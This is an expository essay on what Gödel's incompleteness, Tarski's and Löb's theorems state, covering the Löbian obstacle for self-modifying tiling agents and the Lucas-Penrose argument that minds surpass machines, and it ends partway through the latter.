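# What Gödel's incompleteness theorems state, and how arguments about AI misread them

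## The first incompleteness theorem and its conditions

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic about the limits of proof in formal systems of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel announced the first at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930 and stated both in a paper that appeared in January 1931. The first theorem is, roughly, that if a system of axioms is consistent, includes a modest amount of arithmetic, and has proofs that a computer could in principle check, then there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

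People have since cited the theorems in arguments about God, physics and the law. People also regularly cite them in arguments about artificial intelligence, claiming that a machine cannot think as a person does, or that nobody could ever verify an advanced AI system or align it with human aims. Many of these arguments rely on a one-line version of the first theorem that omits the conditions, which determine whether the theorem applies to a given case.

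In *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, the logician Solomon Feferman (2006) recounts that Gödel was trying to advance the program of David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the day. Hilbert wanted to model mathematical reasoning in formal systems and then prove, by elementary reasoning about finite objects, that those systems never yield a contradiction. Gödel ran into an obstacle while working on such a proof, and his analysis of it became the first theorem.

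### The terms

A formal system F is a precisely specified language with axioms and rules of inference that a computer could check. A proof in F is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. F is effectively axiomatized (many texts say "recursively axiomatized") if an algorithm can tell whether any given sentence is an axiom. "F proves A" means that there is a proof of A in F, whether or not anyone has found it, and "F refutes A" means that F proves the negation of A.

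F is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves the sentence or its negation. A sentence that F neither proves nor refutes is undecidable in F. Logicians also use "undecidable" in a different sense, for a problem that no algorithm solves for all inputs.

All of these definitions concern only symbols and rules, whereas a sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. F is sound if everything it proves is true. The Swedish logician Torkel Franzen (2000) pointed out in *Goedel*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that "A is true" is mathematically equivalent to A itself. For example, to say it is true that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes is just to say that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

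Two systems of arithmetic come up often. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. It is too weak to prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system, and it adds induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

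"Complete" has a different meaning in the *completeness* theorem, which Gödel proved in 1929 for first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "every" and "some" that underlies both Q and PA. There it describes the rules of inference. If a sentence holds in every structure that satisfies some axioms, then there is a proof of it from those axioms. This is compatible with the incompleteness theorem because the ordinary natural numbers are only one of the structures that satisfy PA. Others, called nonstandard models, have extra "infinite" elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. A sentence can be true of the ordinary numbers but false in a nonstandard model. Such a sentence does not follow from the axioms, so the completeness theorem does not imply that it has a proof.

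### What the theorem states

J. Barkley Rosser gave the first theorem its modern form in 1936:

> Let F be a consistent, effectively axiomatized formal system that contains Q. Then F is incomplete, meaning that some sentence of its language is undecidable in F.

Gödel's own version names a particular sentence, now called the Gödel sentence of F or G_F, and it has two halves with different assumptions:

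- If F is consistent, F does not prove G_F.
- If F is 1-consistent, F does not refute G_F.

A system is 1-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with this checkable property". Gödel assumed ω-consistency, which is somewhat stronger, but 1-consistency is enough. Consistency alone does not guarantee that a system cannot refute its own Gödel sentence. For example, adding the negation of PA's Gödel sentence to PA as a new axiom gives a consistent system, because PA does not prove its Gödel sentence. But the new system proves something false about numbers and refutes its own Gödel sentence. Rosser was able to assume only consistency because he used a different undecidable sentence.

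Panu Raatikainen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, explains that a system F counts as containing Q if the language of Q can be translated into the language of F so that the theorems of Q become theorems of F. F therefore does not have to be about numbers. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), which suffices for all ordinary mathematics, meets the condition even though its axioms mention only sets. He also stresses that a system that meets Rosser's conditions stays incomplete under every consistent extension that is still effectively axiomatized. By contrast, a theory that is incomplete only because an axiom was deleted from a complete theory can be made complete again by restoring that axiom.

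Gödel's 1931 proof covered one system, a variant of the one in Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, and certain extensions of it. Logicians needed an exact definition of an algorithm to state the result for every formal system, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied one in 1936.

### Systems that escape

Dropping the conditions one at a time shows what each of them does.

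Some theories with too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply are complete. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and that an algorithm can decide every question in it. Thoralf Skolem did the same in 1930 for multiplication without addition. Alfred Tarski proved that the first-order theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, is complete too, and so is first-order Euclidean geometry. The result about the reals is consistent with Gödel's theorem, even though every whole number is a real number, because no formula in the theory's language picks out the whole numbers among the reals. The language therefore can't express general claims about whole numbers, and the theory contains less arithmetic than Q.

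The theorem also requires the system to be effectively axiomatized, meaning that an algorithm can recognize its axioms. Without this condition, we could take all the sentences that are true of the natural numbers as axioms. That system is consistent, contains Q, and is complete, since for any sentence either it or its negation is true, but no algorithm can recognize its axioms. The École Polytechnique course text derives incompleteness from a slightly stronger fact, that no algorithm can even list the truths of arithmetic. A computer can list the theorems of PA by running through all possible proofs. So the theorems of PA and the truths of arithmetic are different sets, and if PA proves only truths, it must miss some.

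An inconsistent system is complete but useless. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so the system proves every sentence of its language.

Popular statements of the theorem tend to omit one or more of these conditions. Wolchover's Quanta Magazine essay *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (2026) describes a formal system as a "finite set of rules, or axioms" and says that none can ever be complete. But the number of axioms doesn't determine whether the theorem applies. It covers PA, which has infinitely many axioms, but not the theory of a dense ordering with no first or last element, which has only a handful and is complete. A charitable reader could take "finite set of rules" to mean a finite program that generates the axioms, which is close to the real condition. The claim would still omit consistency and the required arithmetic, and it would be false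 of Tarski's geometry, which is clearly a formal system of mathematics and is complete.

### How the proof works

Gödel first turned sentences into numbers. He gave each symbol of the language its own number and coded each string of symbols as a product of prime powers. For example, a string whose symbols have the numbers 3, 1 and 5 gets the code 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁵ = 75,000. Because every number factors into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the string from the code. Proofs are lists of sentences, so they get codes by the same method. The details of the coding do not matter, provided a machine can translate in both directions.

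The second step is to express provability in arithmetic. A computer can check whether a number x codes a proof in F of the sentence with code y. For any relation that can be checked this way, there is an arithmetical formula such that even a system as weak as Q proves every true instance and refutes every false one. From the formula for this relation Gödel formed the provability predicate, Prov_F(y), which abbreviates "there is a number x that codes a proof of the sentence with code y". It holds of the code of a sentence exactly when F proves that sentence. The later steps depend on an asymmetry in what F can prove about provability. If F proves A, then F also proves that A is provable, because it proves that a particular number codes a proof of A, but if F does not prove A, it may be unable to prove that fact, which is a claim about infinitely many numbers.

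The third step is the diagonal lemma. For any formula P(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that F proves "D if and only if P holds of the code of D". Substituting a number into a formula is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. To construct D, let B(x) be the formula "the sentence you get by substituting x into the formula with code x has property P". Substituting B's own code into B gives D. D therefore states that the sentence you get by substituting B's code into B has property P, and that sentence is D itself.

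Apply the lemma to "not provable in F" and the result is G_F, for which F proves:

G_F ↔ ¬Prov_F(⌜G_F⌝)

The corner brackets stand for "the code number of". Writers often gloss G_F as "I am not provable". Raatikainen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advises caution about this reading. The lemma shows that F can prove an equivalence, but equivalent sentences need not have the same meaning.

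Two cases remain. First, suppose F proves G_F. Then some number codes the proof, and F can verify this, so F proves Prov_F(⌜G_F⌝). By the equivalence, F also refutes G_F, so F is inconsistent. Second, suppose F is consistent and refutes G_F. By the equivalence, F proves that some number codes a proof of G_F. No number does, since a consistent F has no proof of G_F. So F has proved a false "there is a number" sentence and is not 1-consistent.

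Rosser changed the sentence so that consistency alone is enough to show that F neither proves nor refutes it. His sentence R_F is equivalent, in F, to "for every proof of R_F there is a refutation of R_F with a smaller code". Suppose F is consistent. If F proves R_F, then there is no refutation, and F can prove that no code smaller than the proof's belongs to one. This contradicts what R_F states, so F also refutes R_F, which is impossible if F is consistent. If F refutes R_F, then there is no proof, and F can prove that no code smaller than the refutation's belongs to one. Any proof would therefore have a larger code than the refutation, which is what R_F states, so F also proves R_F, which is again impossible.

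### "True but unprovable"

Textbooks often describe G_F as true but unprovable. Both halves of that phrase come with a qualification.

If F is consistent, then G_F is true. G_F is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of G_F in F. If that claim were false, some number would code such a proof, and F would prove G_F, which the theorem rules out for any consistent F. Someone who wants to assert G_F outright for a particular F therefore needs grounds for believing that F is consistent. People who claim that humans have special insight tend to skip this step.

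"Unprovable" means unprovable *in F*. If G_F is added to F as an axiom, the new system proves it in one line. The new system then has its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove if it is consistent, and so on without end. The stronger system does not have to be contrived, since ZFC proves the Gödel sentence of PA. Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero, is a more natural example than a Gödel sentence. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot. In his 2006 London Review of Books review of Rebecca Goldstein's *Incompleteness*, Feferman lists among the common misconceptions the idea that there are "mathematical truths which can never be proved". Gödel did not draw that conclusion. The logician Rachael Alvir, whom Wolchover interviewed, points to a footnote in the 1931 paper where Gödel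 notes that his undecidable sentences are undecidable only relative to one system.

The popular idea is partly right, because some arithmetical truths are unprovable even in ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. To prove one of them, mathematicians would need principles beyond those they now accept. The theorem does not settle the philosophical question of whether some truths are beyond *every* acceptable system.

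If F is consistent, F plus G_F and F plus the negation of G_F are both consistent, but G_F is still true. The system with the negation proves a false statement about arithmetic, namely that some number codes a proof of G_F in F. Wolchover writes that when one added axiom makes a statement provable and another makes it refutable, its truth comes to depend on the choice of axiom, which is wrong for Gödel sentences.

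### Equations, and the continuum hypothesis

Gödel sentences are enormous when written out and of little interest in themselves, but the theorem also has a form that involves no proofs or codes. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with integer coefficients for which we seek integer solutions. For example, x² + y² = 2 has four, and x² + y² = 3 has none. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich, who completed the work in 1970, showed that for any set of numbers that an algorithm can list, there is a Diophantine equation with a parameter such that the equation has a solution exactly when the parameter is in the set. It follows that no algorithm can tell, for every Diophantine equation, whether it has a solution. It also follows that for any effectively axiomatized, 1-consistent F that contains Q, some Diophantine equations have no solutions but F cannot prove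 that they have none.

If such an equation had a solution, anyone could confirm it by multiplying and adding. But F cannot prove that the equation has no solution.

The continuum hypothesis is a poor illustration of the first incompleteness theorem, though Wolchover presents it as the statement that "made incompleteness real". The hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen later showed that ZFC cannot prove it, if ZFC is consistent. But their methods had nothing to do with Gödel sentences, and the hypothesis is about arbitrary sets of real numbers, with no arithmetical content. Adding it or its negation to ZFC yields no new theorems about the natural numbers. Most importantly, the argument that G_F is true has no counterpart for the continuum hypothesis. Someone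 who grants that ZFC is consistent can conclude that ZFC's Gödel sentence is true, but learns nothing about whether the continuum hypothesis is true, false or neither. It is at least defensible to say that the truth of the continuum hypothesis depends on one's axioms, but it is a mistake to say the same of arithmetic.

### Franzén's four questions

Torkel Franzén, who wrote the mailing-list post about truth, spent years correcting misuses of the theorem online. In *Gödel on the net*, his collection of replies, he reports finding it invoked in newsgroups about politics, religion and hip-hop. His book *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005) does the same work at length for readers without logic. Its stated purpose, which Vestal (2005), in *Gödel's Theorem*, quotes in a review for the Mathematical Association of America, is to let such readers form "a sober and soundly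 based opinion" of arguments that appeal to the theorem. Franzén died in the spring of 2006. Four questions, drawn from his writings, make a workable test for any use of the theorem outside logic:

1. Is there a formal system at all? One claim from internet discussions that Franzén takes up is that the Bible must be either inconsistent or incomplete. The Bible has no formal language or rules of inference, so neither word applies in the logician's sense.

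2. Does the claim concern the arithmetical sentences that the theorem reaches? The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that physics is inexhaustible because its laws include the rules of mathematics. Feferman replied that a formal theory of physics would indeed leave some arithmetical sentences undecided, while its specifically physical laws could still be complete. He quotes Franzén's livelier version, in which nothing in the theorem excludes "a complete theory of stars, ghosts and cats", as long as one cannot interpret statements about them as statements about the natural numbers.

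3. Does "unprovable" stay relative to that system? Franzén accepts the common remark that one has to go "outside the system" to prove a Gödel sentence, in the sense that no proof of it exists in the system itself. He calls the image "a bit too seductive", because it suggests a general method for stepping outside any system and seeing more. Nobody knows of one.

4. Is the system's consistency known, or only assumed? Franzén's example is PA with Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) as an extra axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the conjecture is true. If the conjecture failed for some number, PA could verify the failure by calculation, and the extra axiom would contradict it. So to see that the system's Gödel sentence is true, one would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture first, and when Franzén wrote nobody had any idea how.

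Franzén's short 2006 article in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society, *The Popular Impact of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, centers on the questions about formal systems and about arithmetical content. The other two questions come from page 126 of the book, a passage that the blog post *more gödel* reproduces.

The test can make a reader too dismissive. In *Gödel's Theorem* (2005), an otherwise very favorable review, the logician Richard Zach says Franzén sometimes gives "too short shrift to quite respectable philosophical arguments". His main example is physics. Zach agrees that Dyson, and Stephen Hawking with a similar argument, drew their conclusions too quickly. But he thinks they had touched on real questions, such as what counts as a physical statement and what it would mean for a physical theory to be complete. He thinks the theorem can help answer these questions once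 someone makes them precise.

His example is Stewart Shapiro's 1983 criticism of Hartry Field. Field had argued that science can do without numbers and that mathematics is only a convenience, because adding it to a theory stated purely in terms of space-time never yields a new conclusion about space-time. Shapiro replied that Field's theory of space-time is rich enough to encode arithmetic. It therefore has a Gödel sentence, which can be stated in terms of points and regions alone. The theory cannot prove that sentence on its own, but it can once mathematics is added. Shapiro's argument passes the second question, which Dyson's fails, because in Field's theory a statement about space can also be a coded statement about numbers.

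## The second theorem, Löb's theorem and Tarski's theorem

Gödel's second theorem concerns Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses "F is consistent". Logicians usually define Con(F) as ¬Prov_F(⌜0 = 1⌝), which means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in F. This is enough to express consistency because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

> Let F be a consistent, effectively axiomatized formal system that contains somewhat more arithmetic than Q. Then F does not prove Con(F).

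The extra arithmetic is a little induction, which F needs to prove general facts about its own proofs. PA and ZFC have far more than enough.

### The derivation

Half of the first theorem is an argument that if F is consistent, then F does not prove G_F. Through the coding, this is an argument about numbers, and it is elementary enough for F to reproduce. F can do so if its provability predicate meets three derivability conditions, which Martin Löb put in their standard form in 1955:

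- D1: If F proves A, then F proves Prov_F(⌜A⌝). Whenever F proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable.
- D2: F proves Prov_F(⌜A → B⌝) → (Prov_F(⌜A⌝) → Prov_F(⌜B⌝)). In words, F proves that if "if A then B" and A are both provable, so is B.
- D3: F proves Prov_F(⌜A⌝) → Prov_F(⌜Prov_F(⌜A⌝)⌝). This is D1 as a theorem of F, and it is where Q can fall short.

The derivation takes four steps.

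1. F proves G_F → ¬Prov_F(⌜G_F⌝), by the construction of G_F. By D1 and D2, F also proves that if G_F is provable, then ¬Prov_F(⌜G_F⌝) is provable.
2. By D3, F proves that if G_F is provable, then Prov_F(⌜G_F⌝) is provable.
3. So F proves that if G_F is provable, then a sentence and its negation are both provable, and therefore 0 = 1 is too. In symbols, F proves Prov_F(⌜G_F⌝) → ¬Con(F).
4. Turned around, this is Con(F) → ¬Prov_F(⌜G_F⌝). The right-hand side is equivalent in F to G_F, so F proves Con(F) → G_F.

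If F proved Con(F), it would therefore prove G_F, which the first theorem rules out for any consistent F. F also proves the converse, G_F → Con(F), because an inconsistent system proves everything, including G_F. So the two sentences are equivalent in F, and a 1-consistent F cannot refute Con(F) either.

### Why the wording of Con(F) matters

The first theorem can be proved with any provability predicate that holds of the right sentences, but the second also depends on how the predicate is defined. Rosser's provability predicate holds of A if there is a proof of A and no refutation of A has a smaller code. If F is consistent, its theorems have no refutations, so Rosser's predicate holds of exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one. But F can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. F has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with some code k, and this is a refutation of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0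 = 1 with a code above k therefore does not count, and F can check the finitely many codes below k one at a time to confirm that none proves 0 = 1.

This does not get around the theorem, because the sentence F proves here does not express consistency. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, points out that even Q can prove the Rosser version for many inconsistent systems. It can do so whenever the system's first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before its first proof of 0 = 1.

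According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feferman called the first theorem extensional and the second intensional, meaning that the second depends on how a formula picks out the provable sentences as well as on which ones it picks out. In 1960 Feferman gave a version that mostly settles which formulas to use. It uses one fixed formula for derivation in logic and requires the formula that picks out the axioms to have the form "there is a number with this checkable property". No consistent extension of PA proves a consistency sentence of this kind about itself.

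### Consistency proofs for PA

The second theorem only rules out a proof of Con(F) *in F*. People often read it as saying that nobody can ever prove a system consistent, but PA has an ordinary mathematical consistency proof. Every axiom of PA is true of the natural numbers, and the rules of inference lead from truths only to truths, so every theorem of PA is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA does not prove it. ZFC can formalize this argument.

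Gerhard Gentzen gave a different proof of PA's consistency in 1936. It uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the first one beyond the whole sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof in PA and showed how to convert any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. An endless descent through these ordinals is impossible, so no proof of a contradiction exists. This principle, called induction up to ε₀, is the only step that goes beyond PA, so by the second theorem PA cannot prove it.

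Franzén observed that such proofs will not persuade anyone who seriously doubts that PA is consistent, since that person will also doubt the principles the proofs use. He added that the second theorem is not the reason for this. Even if PA proved Con(PA), the doubter would learn nothing from it, because an inconsistent PA would prove Con(PA) too.

The second theorem damaged Hilbert's plan to prove strong systems consistent by elementary reasoning. If ZFC does not prove Con(ZFC), then neither does any weaker theory, such as PA. But Gödel allowed in 1931 that there might be elementary reasoning that the formal system in question could not express.

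### Tarski's theorem and soundness

Even a system known to be consistent may prove falsehoods, as in the earlier example of PA plus the negation of PA's Gödel sentence. PA proves that its Gödel sentence is equivalent to Con(PA), so this system is the same as PA plus ¬Con(PA), "PA is inconsistent". It therefore proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. It also proves its own inconsistency, since every proof in PA is also a proof in the larger system. Yet for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, it proves that this number does *not* code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. These theorems don't lead to a contradiction, because the system has nonstandard models in which one of the extra "infinite" elements satisfies the formula for coding such a proof.

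A stronger guarantee is soundness, that everything F proves is true. To express this about F in a single sentence of F's own language, we would need a formula for truth. Alfred Tarski's theorem is that there isn't one:

> Let F be a consistent formal system that contains Q. There is no formula Tr(x) in the language of F such that F proves Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A of that language.

The proof carries out the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") in arithmetic. Suppose there were such a formula, Tr. The diagonal lemma, applied to "not Tr", gives a sentence L for which F proves L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝). By assumption, F also proves Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. F therefore proves L ↔ ¬L, so it is inconsistent.

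A similar argument shows that no arithmetical formula holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. The provability predicate does hold of exactly the codes of PA's theorems, so the true sentences of arithmetic cannot be the same as the theorems of PA. Gödel first reached incompleteness this way, in 1930. He then worked to remove truth from his argument, because some philosophers around him in Vienna regarded the notion as suspect or meaningless.

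A stronger system can define truth for a weaker one. ZFC defines truth for the language of arithmetic, which is how it can formalize the ordinary consistency proof for PA. PA has no such formula for its own language. The best that F can do for its own soundness is an infinite list of sentences, the reflection principle:

Prov_F(⌜A⌝) → A, for each sentence A.

If F is sound, every sentence on the list is true. But if F is consistent, it cannot prove them all, because the instance where A is 0 = 1 amounts to Con(F).

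### Artemov's argument that PA proves its own consistency

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, thinks that consistency should also be expressed as a list of sentences. Con(PA) begins with "for every number", and in a nonstandard model this covers infinite elements that correspond to no actual proof. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov replaces Con(PA) with the scheme "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", one sentence for each of n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. He argues that this scheme is what Hilbert meant by consistency and that PA can prove it.

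Since the scheme has infinitely many members, he needs a finite object that proves all of them. He uses what he calls a selector proof, which consists of a program that takes n and produces a PA proof of the nth sentence, together with a single PA proof that the program always succeeds. The program relies on partial truth formulas. PA has no truth formula for all of arithmetic, but for any fixed level of complexity it has one that works for sentences up to that level. A given derivation contains only finitely many formulas, so one partial truth formula covers them all. PA can then prove that every line of the derivation is true according to this formula. Since 0 = 1 is not true according to it, the derivation does not end in 0 = 1.

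In 2019, Heck objected to an early version of Artemov's argument. Heck pointed out that a fragment of PA proves "for every n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T" for every system T that contains Q, even an inconsistent one such as PA with 0 = 1 as an added axiom. If n does not code such a proof, T can confirm this by checking, and if n does code one, T is inconsistent and so proves everything. Artemov replied that Heck had misread him, because he had himself rejected that condition as inadequate. In his 2026 paper, he accepts that a trivial program of this kind meets the formal definition, so he also requires an informal mathematical proof of consistency, which the selector proof then formalizes.

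That requirement matters because the formal object alone is no evidence of consistency. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the construction to Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory and to every effectively axiomatized extension of PA. Its theorem does not assume that the extension is consistent, so inconsistent systems have selector proofs of this kind too. Any evidence of consistency must come from the informal proof, which is close to the ordinary argument from truth, applied to one derivation at a time.

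The selector proof also does not by itself show that PA is consistent. It establishes in PA that PA *proves* each sentence in the list, but concluding that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 requires assuming that these theorems are true, and PA cannot supply that assumption. Also, when its variables range over the ordinary natural numbers, as intended, Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem, so the dispute is mostly about which formal object should be called "consistency". Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, focuses instead on selector proofs as a technical tool in proof theory, where they are useful however the dispute is resolved.

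### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem determines exactly which instances of the reflection principle F can prove. If F meets the conditions of the second theorem, other than consistency, then:

> F proves Prov_F(⌜A⌝) → A only if F proves A.

The other direction is trivial, since a system that proves A also proves "if B, then A" for any statement B. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture holds" only if it proves Goldbach's conjecture itself, though one might expect it to prove this implication whatever the status of the conjecture.

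The theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem, applied to F plus ¬A:

1. Suppose F proves Prov_F(⌜A⌝) → A. Then F plus ¬A proves ¬Prov_F(⌜A⌝), that is, "F does not prove A".
2. If adding ¬A to F produced a contradiction, F would prove A. F can prove this general fact about proofs. So F plus ¬A, having proved that F does not prove A, also proves that F plus ¬A is consistent.
3. By the second theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So F plus ¬A is inconsistent, which means that F proves A.

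Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. A Gödel sentence is equivalent in F to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether F proves a sentence H that is equivalent in F to its own *provability*. Because of this equivalence, F proves Prov_F(⌜H⌝) → H, so by Löb's theorem F proves H.

### The Löbian obstacle

These results apply to one problem in AI research, where all their conditions are met. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), they model an AI that builds successors or rewrites itself. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

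Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in F that the action achieves its goal. The agent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same F.

1. Building the successor is itself an action, so the first agent must prove in F that the successor's actions will achieve the goal.
2. It cannot go through those actions one by one. Much of the reason to build a successor is that it may find plans that the first agent has not thought of.
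3. The first agent does know the successor's rule. If the successor takes action b, then F proves "if b, then the goal".
4. To get from there to the goal, the first agent needs "if F proves 'if b, then the goal', then if b, then the goal". It needs this for every b that the successor might choose, and each of these sentences is an instance of the reflection principle for F.
5. By Löb's theorem, F proves such an instance only when F already proves "if b, then the goal". The first agent can therefore approve particular actions that it could have justified itself, but it cannot give the successor general approval.

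The same difficulty arises for an agent that wants to rely on its own future conclusions. This use of the theorems passes the test of Franzén's four questions. The agents have a formal system by stipulation, statements about program behavior can be translated into arithmetic, and the conclusion concerns only what F proves. The argument does not depend on the agent knowing that F is consistent.

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. An agent that uses F plus the reflection principle for F can approve a successor that uses F alone. But that successor must then give its own successor a still weaker system, so a chain that starts with ten added layers of reflection has none left after ten generations.

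Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid the loss. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes their two constructions of an endless sequence of agents, in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. In one such sequence, system number n consists of PA plus the scheme "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever system n + 1 proves is true". Each agent can check its own number, and if ZFC is consistent the check always succeeds, so each agent can approve the next. No agent can prove that the check will succeed for *every* n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent, and this prevents Löb's theorem from making the systems inconsistent. The construction works, but the consistency of ZFC is a strange reason for an agent to trust its successor.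 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe the underlying puzzles as "only partially addressed".

Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. Others have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. In a logic of knowledge, for example, "if the agent knows A, then A" is an axiom for every A, and Löb's argument uses these axioms to prove every A. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this.

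Artemov's result does not remove this obstacle, though he believes it removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. As Grobner notes, a selector proof provides no general step from "F proves A" to A, which is the step the first agent lacks.

A more radical approach drops the requirement of proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that probabilistic agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

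The result is easy to prove if such an agent chooses its entire policy at once and payoffs depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For any policy that includes self-modification, an equally good one then produces the same behavior without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later self. Their more realistic result covers an agent that decides one situation at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. This agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the assumptions are strong. Each modification may change only one response, and the agent must value its best future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

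*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated set of research notes, loosens the second assumption. If the agent's estimate is off by some amount, the agent might prefer a self-modification by at most that amount. The notes do not show that the error shrinks as the agent learns. Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice.

The obstacle does not imply that no AI can trust itself or a successor. Even an agent that acts only on proofs in F can use a successor's work if the successor hands over its proofs. For any *particular* number t, F proves "if t codes a proof of A, then A", because F can check whether t codes such a proof. F does not prove the general statement, which also covers proofs the agent has not seen. But failing to prove that statement does not refute it, and if F is sound, the successor's proofs are all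 correct. An agent with other grounds for believing F is sound could act on that belief if its design allowed it, much as mathematicians rely on PA because they find its axioms evidently true. Today's AI systems, which are built on neural networks, do not wait for a proof in a fixed formal system before they act, so the obstacle does not apply to them directly.

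## Does incompleteness show that minds surpass machines?

The best-known philosophical use of the first theorem is an argument that no machine can do everything a human mind can. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the classic version in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), where he argued that the theorem refutes mechanism, the view that a mind can be explained as a machine. If he was right, nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a person, even in principle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*.

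His argument has five steps:

1. A machine applies definite rules to definite starting assumptions, so the arithmetical sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G_F, which F does not prove.
3. The machine therefore cannot produce G_F as true.
4. We can see that G_F is true.
5. So we can do something that this machine cannot, and we are not this machine. The same goes for any other machine.

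One objection is that an engineer could program the machine to add its own Gödel sentence as an axiom, and to keep doing so. Lucas answered that the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even an infinite series of added axioms has to come from a finite rule, which a mind can then take into account. Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a person can outdo only one machine at a time. Lucas replied that one at a time is enough. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist has to name a single machine that is supposed to do everything a mind can, and Lucas then points to something it cannot do. Both replies are good if step 4 is true.

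### Machines that make mistakes

For any program that lists sentences, there is an effectively axiomatized system whose theorems are those sentences and their logical consequences, but that system may be inconsistent. A program that simulated a mathematician's brain would follow exact rules for the firing of simulated neurons, not rules of inference, and the simulated mathematician would make mistakes.

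Lucas compared human inconsistencies to the occasional malfunctions of a machine. He argued that a fundamentally inconsistent machine would leave its contradictions uncorrected and would assert anything, which people do not do. But a program that prints a contradiction will print everything else only if its designers made it draw every logical consequence of what it has printed.

Lucas also considered a machine that adopts unproved statements as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction, which the logician Hartley Rogers had suggested. He replied that any definite rule for choosing axioms gives another formal system, with its own Gödel sentence. This is wrong for some machines that can withdraw claims. Consider a program that starts with a claim for each Diophantine equation that it has no solution. The program then searches for solutions to all the equations in turn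 and withdraws a claim whenever it finds one. For each equation it eventually settles on the right answer. The claims it never withdraws are exactly the true ones, and no algorithm can list them, so the first theorem does not apply to that set. They include an equivalent of the Gödel sentence of every consistent F. But the program has no way to determine at any given moment which of its current claims are final.

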